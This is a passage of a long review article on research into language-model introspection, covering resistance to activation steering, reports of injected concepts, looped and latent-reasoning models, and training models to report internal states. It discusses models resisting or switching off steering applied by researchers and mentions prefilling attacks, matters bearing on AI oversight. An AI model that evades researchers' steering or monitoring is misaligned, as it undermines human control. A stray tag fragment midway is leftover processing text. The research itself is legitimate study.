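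Steered answers scored 8.7 on average with no opening and 30.4 when they continued from an on-topic opening. Text after a natural correction scored 54.5. That is 45.8 points above the answers with no opening, 2.1 times the 21.8-point gain from on-topic text alone. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* accepts in its lay summary that off-topic text often triggers the restart, but concludes that ordinary text continuation cannot fully explain why the model then stays on topic.

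How the researchers chose the episodes could produce much of this gap. They counted a correction as steering resistance only if it raised the score, so the 447 episodes leave out failed restarts. The continuations from on-topic text were not selected this way. A fair comparison has to include the failed restarts, which were about half of all restarts in the main experiment. If failed restarts scored around 8.7, the average for all restarts would be about 32, almost the same as the 30.4 from an on-topic opening, though the true figure could well be higher.

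The visible text also differed between the two conditions. After a natural correction, the context contains the off-topic attempt and a statement that it was wrong. In the probability example, Llama had just written that its methods "are not real". An on-topic opening contains no such statement. The researchers could check how much this matters by giving the steered model a failed attempt and apology from another run and seeing how well it continues.

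The repetition penalty might also help the model return to the topic. The researchers used this setting to prevent endless repetition under steering, and it makes words less likely once they have appeared. By its second attempt, the model has already used many words about standing and sitting, so the penalty works against the distracting topic. After an on-topic opening, it works against the words needed to stay on topic. The penalty cannot cause restarts by itself, since none appeared without steering, but it could favour the natural corrections here.

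Resistance can also come from layers that cancel a disturbance without anything detecting it. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They found that the states real text produces lie in separate basins, regions into which the layers draw nearby states. When they inserted artificial states, these behaved more like natural ones as they passed through further layers.

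On this account, steering works when it moves a state from one basin into another. Moving the state at a single token into the refusal basin made Llama 3 8B refuse a harmless request. A weaker push leaves the state in its original basin, and the later layers pull it back. This fits McKenzie and colleagues' finding that restarts were most common at moderate strengths. On-topic text might also place later states further from the boundary, so that the same push no longer moves them across. That could account for the first 21.8 points, but it doesn't explain why natural corrections gain more, or why a model writes "Wait".

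### Removing 26 features

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for internal features that contribute to the restarts. They took one normal answer from Llama to each of the 38 questions, then shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong question. Using a search tool, they found 26 features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They then repeated the steering experiment with all 26 held at zero.

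| Llama 3.3 70B under steering | Restarted | Improved by restarting | Share of restarts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other change | 7.4% | 3.8% | 51% |
| 26 selected features removed | 5.5% | 2.8% | 51% |
| 26 random features removed | 7.9% | 4.2% | 53% |
| Told to watch for drift | 31.7% | 14.8% | 47% |

The random features were active as often and as strongly as the selected ones, so the drop is not a general effect of removing active features. It is also unlikely to be due to chance, since each of the first two conditions had nearly 4,900 trials. The quality of first attempts hardly changed, so removing the selected features did not make the model's answers worse in general. It did make the model less likely to restart, but three quarters of the restarts remained.

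It is less clear what the features do. The full results support a more cautious reading than the researchers' February 2026 description of the result as evidence for "dedicated internal consistency-checking circuits", which AE Studio's *Introducing the AE Alignment Podcast* repeated. Only 18 of the 26 features were more active on mismatched answers, and several of these have labels with no apparent connection to consistency checking, such as one for the acknowledgments in academic papers. The other eight were more active on matched answers. On 20 new questions, removing just those eight reduced successful restarts from 5.0% to 2.9%, while removing just the other 18 reduced them to 3.3%. Each percentage represents only 7 to 12 answers, but the researchers had not expected the eight to matter at all. They no longer claim to have found a clear off-topic detector.

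The features also responded to the text. The researchers found them using ordinary answers from an unsteered model, whose only fault was that they didn't fit the question. A feature found this way may represent "this doesn't answer the question", which is a fact about the text.

In 146 successful corrections, the features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that stayed on topic. Their activity began to fall before the model wrote its correction. A comparison with off-topic answers that the model never corrected would be more useful, because the higher activity may show only that the model was off topic, not what made it restart.

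### Asking for corrections and training for them

Adding one sentence to the question had a much larger effect than removing the features. The sentence was an instruction to stop whenever the model noticed it was drifting and return to the question. With it, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 31.7% of trials instead of 7.4%, and successful restarts rose from 3.8% to 14.8% of trials. In Llama 3.1 8B, successful restarts rose from 0.4% to 2.2%. The share of restarts that succeeded did not rise in the larger model, so its gain came from trying more often.

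In other prompts, the researchers told the model that it was being steered and which feature was responsible. These prompts helped Llama 3.3 70B less than the instruction to watch for drift, although they accurately described what was happening inside the model. A model can watch for drift just by checking its text against the question.

Next, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to correct itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote example answers that began on the wrong topic, followed by an admission of the mistake and a second attempt. In one, an explanation of how to add fractions turns into an account of Roman aqueducts before returning to common denominators. The researchers mixed these with normal answers in nine different proportions. They trained the model only on the part from the admission onwards, so that it would learn to recover from digressions without learning to produce them.

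The more such training examples the model saw, the more often it restarted under steering. Successful restarts rose to 18.3% of trials, nearly five times the rate of the untrained 70-billion-parameter model. But the share of restarts that succeeded stayed flat, even though the training examples included good answers to the same 38 questions. McKenzie and colleagues say on their web page that the training taught the model how to recover, which the paper's results contradict.

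McKenzie and colleagues suggest that real self-monitoring may need more than this kind of imitation. The flat success rate is weak evidence for that, because prompting Llama 3.3 70B had the same effect, and they believe that model does monitor itself. A simpler explanation is that steering interferes with the second attempt as much as the first, regardless of why the model restarted. Steering did not produce the digressions in the training examples, so the model could only have learned to respond to off-topic text, and this was enough to make restarts common.

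### Resistance in other experiments

No independent group seems to have repeated the experiment, and the largest model tested dates from 2024. AE Studio, the company where most of the researchers work, is continuing the project with a grant from the UK AI Security Institute.

The blog post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes an informal test on Google's Gemma 3 models. The author asked the models what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while steering them towards "owl". The smaller models gave the wrong answer, while the larger ones became incoherent before giving it. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, so one push is not enough to override them. A commenter replied that the steering may be too crude for larger models. Neither explanation requires monitoring, and the test didn't look for restarts.

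*AntiPaSTO* (2026), which steers models by a different method, supports the commenter. It found that larger models were harder to steer at the default settings, but that this probably reflected how much effort went into finding good settings. Only Llama 3.1 8B was still hard to steer after further searching, and it almost never restarted in McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, so a model can evidently be hard to steer without openly correcting itself.

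Detecting steering doesn't guarantee resistance to it either. *Steering Awareness* (2025) found that models trained to detect steering became more susceptible to it.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B a tool that removed whatever direction the researchers had added, so the model could end the steering instead of working against it. When they steered it strongly towards negative states, it called the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4% to 5% for positive ones. In one such turn, it also wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences. The low rate for random directions makes it unlikely that the model was removing just any disturbance it could find. But the model may have been reacting to gloomy text it had written under negative steering, or the steering may have made it more inclined to abandon whatever it was doing.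 To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to give an unsteered copy the same tool and the same gloomy text.

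## Detecting altered states and unintended words

A steered model that drifts off topic can detect the drift by reading its own answer. Lindsey prevented this in an experiment that kept the conversation the same in every condition and changed only the model's internal states. The experiment comes closer than any other to testing whether a model checks its words against what it meant to write.

### Disowning a planted word

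Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He prefilled a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

He then repeated the conversation, but added the direction for "bread" to the model's internal states while it processed the original sentence. The model now accepted the word more often. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.1 said it had meant "bread" and made up a reason, then backed away from it because it was so strange.

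The experiment used 50 random sentence-word pairs, and another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each reply called the word an accident. Injecting the direction for an unrelated word reduced the apologies less, so an arbitrary disturbance does not fully explain the effect. Injecting "bread" only during the later question had no similar effect, so a bias towards "bread" at the time of the verdict isn't enough. Lindsey also had the model copy out the sentence, to check that the injection had not replaced the text the model had read.

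He tested nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, along with versions trained to avoid refusals. Apologies fell most in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, though many other models showed a smaller drop. The comparisons use each model's best layer and injection strength. Choosing the best of many settings on only 50 pairs tends to exaggerate an effect, so the small drops may mean little. The scoring may have exaggerated the effect further, because it counted a reply as accepting the word even if the reply claimed the word and then withdrew the claim.

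The transcript contains no sign of the injection, so the change in verdict must come from the stored states. But in ordinary use nobody alters those states, and the model could reconstruct what it had expected to say from re-reading alone.

### An intention or an expectation

A model could judge whether it would have written "bread" by working out its reply to the sentence again, or by looking up the prediction it made at the time. Lindsey takes his result as evidence that some models look up the prediction, although he allows for strategies in between. The injection doesn't cleanly distinguish the two, because he altered the states at the sentence and not just the prediction that followed. If the altered states make the sentence seem connected with bread, a model that used them to work out its reply again would also find "bread" sensible and accept it. This would also explain why the model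 could offer reasons for the word.

Even if the model does look up its prediction, it may not be monitoring itself. Shiller's argument in *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* suggests the simpler explanation that the model only compares the word with a stored expectation. A model predicts every token, no matter who is speaking, so it could detect that "bread" was unlikely without representing any intention of its own.

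Lindsey suggests a similar mechanism, in which certain attention heads compare the word in the reply with the word the model had predicted. Information about how surprising recent words were helps a model predict what comes next, so pretraining could have produced such heads. He calls the prediction an intention because, in the assistant's turn, the model's predictions determine what it writes.

An experiment could distinguish these readings by putting the odd word in someone else's turn and asking the model whether that person meant it. If injecting "bread" changes this answer as much as it changes the answer about the model's own turn, the model is judging whether a word fits the conversation. If the injection changes only the answer about its own turn, the model must at least treat its own predictions differently from its expectations about other people.

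### Reporting an injected concept

In a better-known experiment, Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network, then asked it directly whether it detected one and what it was about. Lindsey found the direction for each word by subtraction, much as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues later did, and injected it from just before the question until the end of the answer.

Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when a concept was injected at the best strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. To succeed, it had to give a coherent answer, say that it detected a thought before mentioning the concept, and name the right concept. None of the released models reported detecting a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

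The order matters because a steered model tends to write about the injected concept and could then infer the injection from its own text. In one trial with "amphitheaters", Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything. It then began describing its mental state as typical, wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence, remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. Re-reading fully explains that report, so it did not count as a success.

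An injection might also make the model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the injections did not make the model say yes more often. Another possibility is that the model says yes because that gives it a chance to talk about the concept. Lindsey changed the prompt so that the model could talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected 18% of the injections in 50 trials.

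Opus 4.1 sometimes detected meaningless directions too, so detecting an injection doesn't require a recognisable concept. It reported a thought in 9 of 100 trials with random directions, but only at about four times the strength that worked best for real concepts. Injecting the reverse of a concept's direction worked about as well as injecting the direction itself, although it isn't clear what the reverse of "bread" would mean. In these trials the model named things like mirrors, water and Pennsylvania, with no clear pattern.

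The explanation in the prompt helped a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 answers seemed to describe the injected concept. A model working on a maths problem has no such explanation of what to look for.

In another test, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the models did well above chance both at copying the sentence exactly and at giving a word related to the concept when asked what word they were thinking about. The injection therefore hadn't made them misread the text. But it could have produced the related word directly, as in his example of a model stimulated to say "love". Lindsey also considers the test's result unsurprising.

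An outside observer who had only the transcript could not do what Opus 4.1 did in the main experiment, so the paradigm tests privileged access. An observer who could also read the model's live states could detect nearly every injection by recomputing the states from the text and comparing them with the live ones, but this takes another run through the network. That extra computation matters under the definition Song and colleagues propose.

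### Telling the model how introspection could work

Lindsey kept steering the model while it answered. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switched the steering off before asking their question, so the only trace of the injection left in their 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was in its KV cache. The model reported an injection in just 0.3% of the trials that had one. When the prompt included accurate information about how a model might introspect, the rate rose to 39.9%, while false reports increased by only 0.6%.

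They also measured how much the model's answers revealed about which of nine concepts they had injected. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts every time would take about 3.2 bits of information. The answers carried 0.61 bits with the ordinary prompt and 1.05 bits with the explanation, so they were informative but far from reliable.

The explanation didn't name the concept in the model's cache, so the model must already have had that information, and the prompt changed whether it used it. To find where the information was lost, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to a middle layer to show which words the model would predict from that layer. The middle layers showed clear signs of detecting the injection, even when the model's answer denied it, and these signs faded in the last few layers.

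These results don't show that the model recognised a past state as its own. If traces of "cats" remain in the cache, the model may pick "cats" from a list of concepts only because the word has become more probable. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) raise this objection in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* and call for distinguishing words that steering has made more likely from words the model has recognised.

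### Detecting something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. The table shows the rates at each model's best layer, averaged over injection strengths and excluding incoherent answers.

| Model | Detected an injection | Named the right concept | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
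| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

There were so few trials without an injection that the true rate of false reports could still be as high as 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama, but both models detected injections at far higher rates.

A model that has to name something seems to fall back on a default word. When Qwen named the wrong concept, its answer was "apple" 75% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, but at only 21%. The models' other wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things, regardless of the injected concept. A version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals also tended to name "apple" or "elephant" when it reported thoughts that Lindsey had never injected.

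Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On their account, a model gets the concept right only when steering makes it talk about that concept anyway. If models did recognise the injected concept, even their wrong guesses should be related to it.

Three further experiments supported this. The first replaced the model's opening "Ok" with the name of the injected concept. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4. The gain in naming is unsurprising, since the text already contained the answer. But the inserted word alone was not enough to prompt a report, since neither model reported an injected thought when there was no injection.

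Next, they stopped steering Qwen at the end of the prompt. It detected injections about as often as before, but it named the right concept much less often when the injection was at a later layer. Finally, they looked at how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Steering apparently takes time to pull the model away from its default.

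A detector of this kind could be useful even if it can't identify what it has detected. It is less clear that Qwen's detector responds to Qwen's own states. When Lederman and Mahowald asked steered Qwen whether they had injected a thought into a different model, it said yes at many layers as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one layer and strength where this happened less, it still claimed to feel as though it had hands in 29% of coherent answers, and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%.

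At the layers the researchers went on to study, Qwen said yes more often about its own injected thoughts than to any of these questions. But they had chosen those layers because Qwen seldom said yes about the other model there, so we should expect some advantage. They still conclude that open models seem able to introspect. They compare the result to a 1977 account by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people can notice that something is happening in their minds but make up an explanation of what it is.

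### Altered states and odd input

A strange prompt can produce an unusual state without any tampering. Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and trials with an injection, so "someone altered my states" and "my current state is unusual" were true in exactly the same trials. The model would score equally well by detecting either.

Singh and colleagues separated the effects of injection and prompting with a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept but nobody alters its internal states. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose internal states only Anthropic can alter, so they used four open models. These models often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them towards the concept, even after being told to distinguish the two.

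Whether this confusion disqualifies them depends on what one wants from introspection. A person can know that they feel dizzy without knowing whether an illness or a fairground ride caused it. But when the text is the cause, a model can find the problem by reading, so its report is not evidence that introspection offers any benefit beyond re-reading.

Singh and colleagues also require an experiment to separate a first-order account, in which the model reacts to its states, from a second-order account, in which it represents something about them. A model that passed their test would not automatically meet this requirement. For instance, it might tell an injection from a strange prompt because "bread" is active in its states and no word in the text explains it. The model could make that comparison without representing the activity as its own.

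Behaviour alone is therefore unlikely to settle the matter, so researchers also need evidence from inside the network. Ideally they would find a component that produces the reports and can fail while the model's ordinary abilities stay intact. Singh and colleagues say they aim this requirement at a strong view of introspection, on which a model has a dedicated way to inspect its states. They don't attribute that view to Lindsey, and note that some philosophers think people know their own minds by ordinary inference.

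In re-examining the experiment where models predicted labels derived from their own states, Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to read an arbitrary direction. The original labels largely depended on whether a sentence described something immoral. Singh and colleagues scrambled the labels used to train the probe, which gave a direction with no such meaning. Llama 3.1 8B then did little better than always guessing the more common label.

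In a second case, models had predicted whether their own knowledge or a false statement in the prompt, such as "The capital of France is Rome", dominated their internal states. A simple classifier that saw only two words from the prompt, "France" and "Rome" in this example, predicted this at least as well. On two versions of the task, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% and 42% of the time, compared with 57% and 50% for the classifier.

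These results count against a general ability to read internal states. They don't exclude narrower abilities, because training doesn't reward a model for reading a meaningless direction. Gemma uses the verdict it stores after a trivia answer, which shows that a state can influence a judgement when training has made that state useful.

### Distorted answers and failed replications

Some researchers think injections merely distort the model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, injecting a concept pushes the model towards answering "yes" to any question, which entirely accounts for its apparent success at saying whether a thought is present. *Introspection or entropy?* reproduced Anthropic's results on open models, then compared how injections shift the probability of "yes" on the introspective question and on factual questions unrelated to the concept. It concludes that current open models' reports merely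 correlate with their states.

This explanation fits small models better than large ones. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections made Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B less likely to say yes to ordinary questions whose answer was no. But ordinary questions may be too easy a control. Qwen's answers about hands and cows suggest that an injection can produce a yes when the question resembles the one about injected thoughts by also mentioning researchers and strange experiences.

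Results for Llama 3.1 405B also conflict. *emergent introspection does not replicate on llama 3 1 405b* found no successes in 400 attempts, while Lederman and Mahowald found that the same model detected up to 31.7% of injections. The post attributes the difference to its stricter criterion, which requires the model to both detect an injection and name the concept. That can't be the whole explanation, since Lederman and Mahowald's Llama also named up to 12.9% of the concepts correctly. At that rate, the post would almost certainly have found at least one success.

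The choice of layer may matter more. The post's additional sweep used 70, 90 and 100, which appear to be layer numbers. Lederman and Mahowald had their best results with Llama at layer 30 and their worst at layers 70 and 80, and they describe their results as very sensitive to prompt wording. An ability that appears or disappears with such choices would be hard to rely on.

### Looking for the mechanism

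If researchers could trace how a model produces its reports, they would not have to guess at the process from its answers. Lindsey suggests that a model might contain neurons that each respond when activity along a certain direction is higher than usual for the prompt, which would require the network to take context into account. He doubts that a single mechanism explains all his results. In Opus 4.1, injections affected the verdict on planted words most at a layer just past the middle, but had no such effect at the layer that worked best for reporting injected thoughts.

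The logit lens gives some evidence that models detect injections internally before they answer. Lederman and Mahowald looked at trials in which their two models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it dropped again in the late layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Qwen model. This suggests that counting models' reports underestimates how often they register an injection, although a higher probability of "yes" is still not a representation of the model's own state.

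Two studies from 2026 look for the mechanism. *Mechanisms of introspective awareness* uses Gemma 3 27B, which did best among the open models of similar size it tested. It counts a model as introspectively aware only if the model reports a thought more often with an injection than without one. This rules out a model that always says yes, but not one that says yes because the injection biases it toward that answer, so the behaviour alone doesn't resolve the critics' objection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* sets a higher standard by applying all four of Lindsey's conditions.

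Singh and colleagues regard the research on Gemma as a first step towards the internal evidence they ask for. Both sides already accept that models may have a circuit that only detects anomalies, which would explain the reports without meeting Singh and colleagues' requirement.

### A year of attempts to reproduce the result

On 4 December 2026, Shiller and the research organisation Eleos AI published the broadest set of replications so far. He repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how well explanations other than introspection could account for the results. He concludes that these explanations account for much of what looks like introspection and generally weaken the case for it.

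Many models have learned to deny having mental states, so they may say no when asked about injected thoughts, regardless of what is happening in their networks. Lindsey saw signs of this in some older Claude models, which were reluctant to take part and did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. However, some of those versions also reported injected thoughts when there were none. Scores can therefore reflect how willing a model is to make claims about itself.

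Shiller considers the question open. The most plausible candidates for introspection are the leading companies' own models, whose internal states outsiders can't alter. Since he can explain similar results in open models without introspection, he thinks researchers with access to the companies' models should show that those models are different. Lindsey's results are the obvious place to start, because Opus 4.1 made no false reports, showed no general tendency to say yes and had a fair record of naming the right concept, though nobody has published a gaslight test of it.

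### What the ability would be good for

Lindsey expects that reliable introspection would let models report their uncertainty, find flaws in their reasoning and explain what drives their decisions. Recognising unintended words has a more immediate use. People sometimes prefill a model's reply with the start of a harmful answer to get it to continue, and a model that noticed the words were not its own could stop. Even a vague sense that something is wrong could help a model mid-solution if it prompted the model to check its work. Adding random noise to a reasoning model's states made it write "Wait" somewhat more often, so it is possible that disturbed states can prompt such checks.

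These studies measured how often models reported an injection, named a concept or said they hadn't intended a word. None tested whether introspection helped models solve more problems. Lindsey presents the prefilling experiment as a case of models introspecting naturally for a useful purpose, but even in that experiment the user had to ask whether the word was an accident.

With a small change to the experiment, researchers could measure a benefit. In the problem about Eliza's wages, they could plant the wrong overtime rate of 1.5 and inject "1.5" into the model's earlier states, so that the error no longer conflicts with what the model expected. If the model then corrected the error less often than after an irrelevant injection, its stored expectation must normally help it recover. The researchers would also have to check that the model could still solve the problem from the beginning, to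 make sure the injection hadn't just changed how it understood the problem.

Even a positive result would apply mainly to planted errors, since a model's own mistakes seldom conflict with its predictions.

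## Giving models new access to their internal states

Most of the models discussed so far were not designed or trained to examine their own processing. If they gain little from internal access, that may only be because they have so little of it. Researchers have tried to provide more by changing the network so that it can access more of its earlier processing, training models to report on their internal states, and giving them software tools to inspect themselves.

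### Running the same layers again

text's absence of one, so none is used.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
A looped model eases the depth limit of ordinary transformers by sending each token's state through the same stack of layers several times, so that lower layers can use what higher ones have computed. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced a looped model called Ouro. Its larger version has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which it runs four times before predicting each token. In the algebra example, whatever the top layer computed at the "11" on the first pass would reach the bottom layer on the second, without the model writing anything. The limit still applies on the last pass, because no layer can use what the top layer adds then.

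The table shows the percentage of problems that the reasoning version of Ouro solved with different numbers of passes.

| Test | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 39.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 2.0 | 40.7 | 50.7 | 50.3 | 24.3 |

The second pass brings by far the largest gain, but these figures probably exaggerate its value. The researchers had trained this version with four passes, so stopping it after one cuts its computation short at every token, and small errors can add up over a long piece of reasoning. On MMLU, where the base version doesn't have to write out its reasoning, the second pass raised accuracy from 51.6% to 67.6%, and using all four passes raised it to 74.6%.

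Four passes also take about four times the computation, so Ouro uses about as much per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters, and it performs roughly like a model of that size. It scored slightly higher than Qwen3-8B on OlympiadBench (76.4% against 75.3%) and lower on AIME 2024 (64.7% against 73.0%). Ouro was trained on only about a fifth as much text, so looping may provide some benefit beyond the added computation. It doesn't help a model store more facts, though. In tests with invented biographies, small models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

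None of this requires self-monitoring. The second pass receives a state about the problem and works on it further, just as additional layers would.

An experiment meant to save memory also tested what happens when a model's early layers can read results from later passes. Ouro normally stores a separate set of keys and values for each of its four passes, but the researchers kept only one set for the tokens the model generated. When they kept the fourth pass's set, even the first layer could read earlier tokens in their most fully processed form, which it normally can't. Accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed (78.9%), and on another mathematics test it fell from 82.4% to 80.4%. When they kept only the first pass's set, GSM8K accuracy fell to 18.7%. The model evidently relies on results stored during later passes, although unfamiliar states may explain some of the drop. Giving its early layers those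 results didn't make it more accurate, but they hadn't been trained to use them.

### A gate that decides when to stop

Ouro also has a small "exit gate" that comes close to self-monitoring by design. After each pass, the gate reads the model's state and estimates whether to stop. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) explains that in the last stage of training, the developers freeze the rest of the model and train only the gate, based on how much one more pass would help.

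On MMLU, a gate trained this way reached 66% accuracy with an average of 2.5 passes. Always using two passes gave about 60% and always using three gave about 67%, so choosing between them at random would give about 64%. The trained gate was therefore about two percentage points better than random choice, while a gate without the special training was no better. A simple rule that stopped once the state had almost stopped changing came within one or two points of the trained gate, so an elaborate assessment isn't needed for much of the benefit.

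Jan Kirin tested the gate on whole questions in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, using logic puzzles and a version of Ouro trained further with reinforcement learning. Given two attempts at each question, this model solved 38% with one pass and 84% with two. Kirin then used the gate to choose which questions received more passes, and compared this with assigning the same numbers of passes at random. The gate beat 95% of the random assignments at only one of 19 computing budgets. With only 50 test questions, a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. Choosing the number of passes for each question is also cruder than choosing it for each token, as Ouro's gate normally does.

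### Correctness signals across the passes

Kirin mainly asked whether a looped model's internal states predict if its answer will be right before it gives one. Kirin first released the study in July 2026 and rewrote it in November with stricter controls. The probe that scored 0.76 used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on each puzzle. On a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles, token probabilities and simple facts about the question, such as its length, predicted success just as well as the internal states did (both scored 0.68).

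Question difficulty doesn't explain all of the probe's success. Given one right and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe rated the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But a classifier that weighed the words in the same 48 tokens did so in 75%. Both seem to have detected how soon an answer stated its conclusion. The wrong answer usually did so sooner, and in pairs where it didn't, the probe was right only 52% of the time. Re-reading the opening of the solution would therefore have been about as informative as reading the states. On another version of Ouro, the probe's result was too close to chance to be conclusive.

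The passes did make some information easier to read. Kirin trained probes on an early layer to pick the best of several finished answers. They succeeded 40% of the time after the first pass, 56% after the second and 63% after the third, compared with 28% for guessing. The same kind of probe also worked on an ordinary 40-layer transformer, so this information doesn't depend on looping.

Kirin then tried to improve the model's answers. Steering the model along directions chosen in seven ways brought no consistent improvement. On four tasks, disturbing the model's internal state and letting it continue produced a right answer in 61% of cases, compared with 75% for the same number of ordinary attempts. Training a small add-on to respond to one direction made no clear difference either.

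Software could still use a probe to decide which answers to trust. Accuracy was 92.6% on the 70% of answers the probe rated highest, compared with 88.4% when the software used only surface features such as length and token probability. Kirin suggests that training never connected these signals to the quality of the model's output. If so, looping gives the model more chances to use a correctness signal, but training hasn't taught it to do so.

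### Feeding a state back in place of a word

Latent reasoning removes the depth limit more completely. Instead of choosing a word after each step, the model feeds its state from the top of the stack back in at the bottom as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes the process as

$$h_t = F(x, e_1, \ldots, e_t), \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

Here x is the question, F is the transformer, h_t is its state at the latest position, and g either leaves that state unchanged or applies a learned transformation. After a set number of these steps, the model answers in words. If the top layers at the "11" encoded signs that the solution was wrong, the bottom layers could use that information at the next step even if the model never wrote "wait".

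*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) distinguishes methods that produce the hidden steps one at a time, as in the formula above, from methods that work on all the steps together.

A state can also hold much more than a word. A token from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries at most 17 bits of information. A state of 4,096 numbers could carry 4,096 bits even if each number held only one reliable bit. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues on these grounds that written reasoning loses information that latent reasoning could keep. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that a fed-back state could represent several possible next steps at once, whereas writing commits the model to one of them.

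But a model may not use this capacity. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that fed-back states closely resemble written reasoning steps in their geometry, and that a simple linear calculation can recover the text of those steps from the states. This is unsurprising, because developers train such models on written reasoning. The Coconut method starts from written solutions and gradually replaces parts of them with states, while CODI trains a model to compress written reasoning into states. If a state contains little beyond what the written step would have, feeding it back saves writing but gives the model little new information.

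These findings do not show that fed-back states work better than written reasoning. A fair test would have to control for computation, since every written token and every fed-back state takes another forward pass. Researchers could give a model the same number of extra steps but replace the fed-back states with fixed placeholders that carry no information about the problem. If the model did just as well, it would have benefited from the extra computation and not from access to its earlier states.

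*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) weighs evidence from many earlier studies on whether reasoning helps because of the written text, the internal states, or simply more sequential computation. It accepts that more computation helps, but favours the internal states as a working hypothesis because particular states are closely tied to success. Even if that hypothesis is correct, the gain would come from reusing internal states, which doesn't require self-monitoring.

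### Training a model to report injected concepts

Lindsey suggested that a little training might reduce the differences between models in how well they introspect. Fonseca Rivera (2025), in *Training Introspective Behavior*, tried this with DeepSeek-7B, a small open model that almost never reported injected concepts. In half of the training examples, Fonseca Rivera injected one of 40 concepts at the last token of the prompt and taught the model to reply that it detected an injected thought about that concept. The other half had no injection, and the correct reply was that the model detected nothing.

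Before training, the model detected and named the injected concept in 1 of 240 trials, and it reported an injection in 4 of 60 trials that had none. After training, it detected 95% of injections of 20 new concepts and named the right concept in 70% of trials. Naming accuracy was 85% at the weakest of four injection strengths but 55% at the strongest, partly because strong injections made the model repeat itself. The trained model made no false reports in 60 trials without an injection.

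The experiment controls well for the text, since the prompts were the same with and without an injection. The injection ended before the model began to write, so when the model named the concept several words into its reply, it had to draw on states stored at the end of the prompt. Training therefore made this kind of reuse reliable, even in a small model.

It is less clear that the model learned to monitor itself. It may have learned to translate unusual directions in its states into words, and Fonseca Rivera accepts that this could be pattern-matching without any awareness of them. The training also contrasted injections only with ordinary prompts, so a strange prompt might trigger the same report, as happened with other models in the gaslight test by Singh and colleagues.

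Fonseca Rivera's scores measure the model's reports, not whether it became better at solving problems. A model that can name an injected concept such as "volcano" may be no better at noticing that it dropped a minus sign, because its training never linked internal signs of an error to a correction.

Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, is more hopeful. Li describes early results in which models learned to explain their own computations better than other models could, especially when there were few training examples. Li argues that a model might catch a false statement before making it if it understood its own mechanisms. However, Li leaves open whether learning to explain itself would interfere with a model's general abilities. Training also changes the model, so the explanations may be out of date by the time it has learned them.

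### Practising reflection that never appears in the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes counterfactual reflection training, which Anthropic's researchers used to test whether practice at reflecting changes how a model behaves when it isn't asked to reflect. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 ten thousand tasks and interrupted it partway through each one with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model wrote a reflection using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained it to produce the reflection without the principles in the prompt. They did not train it on the tasks themselves.

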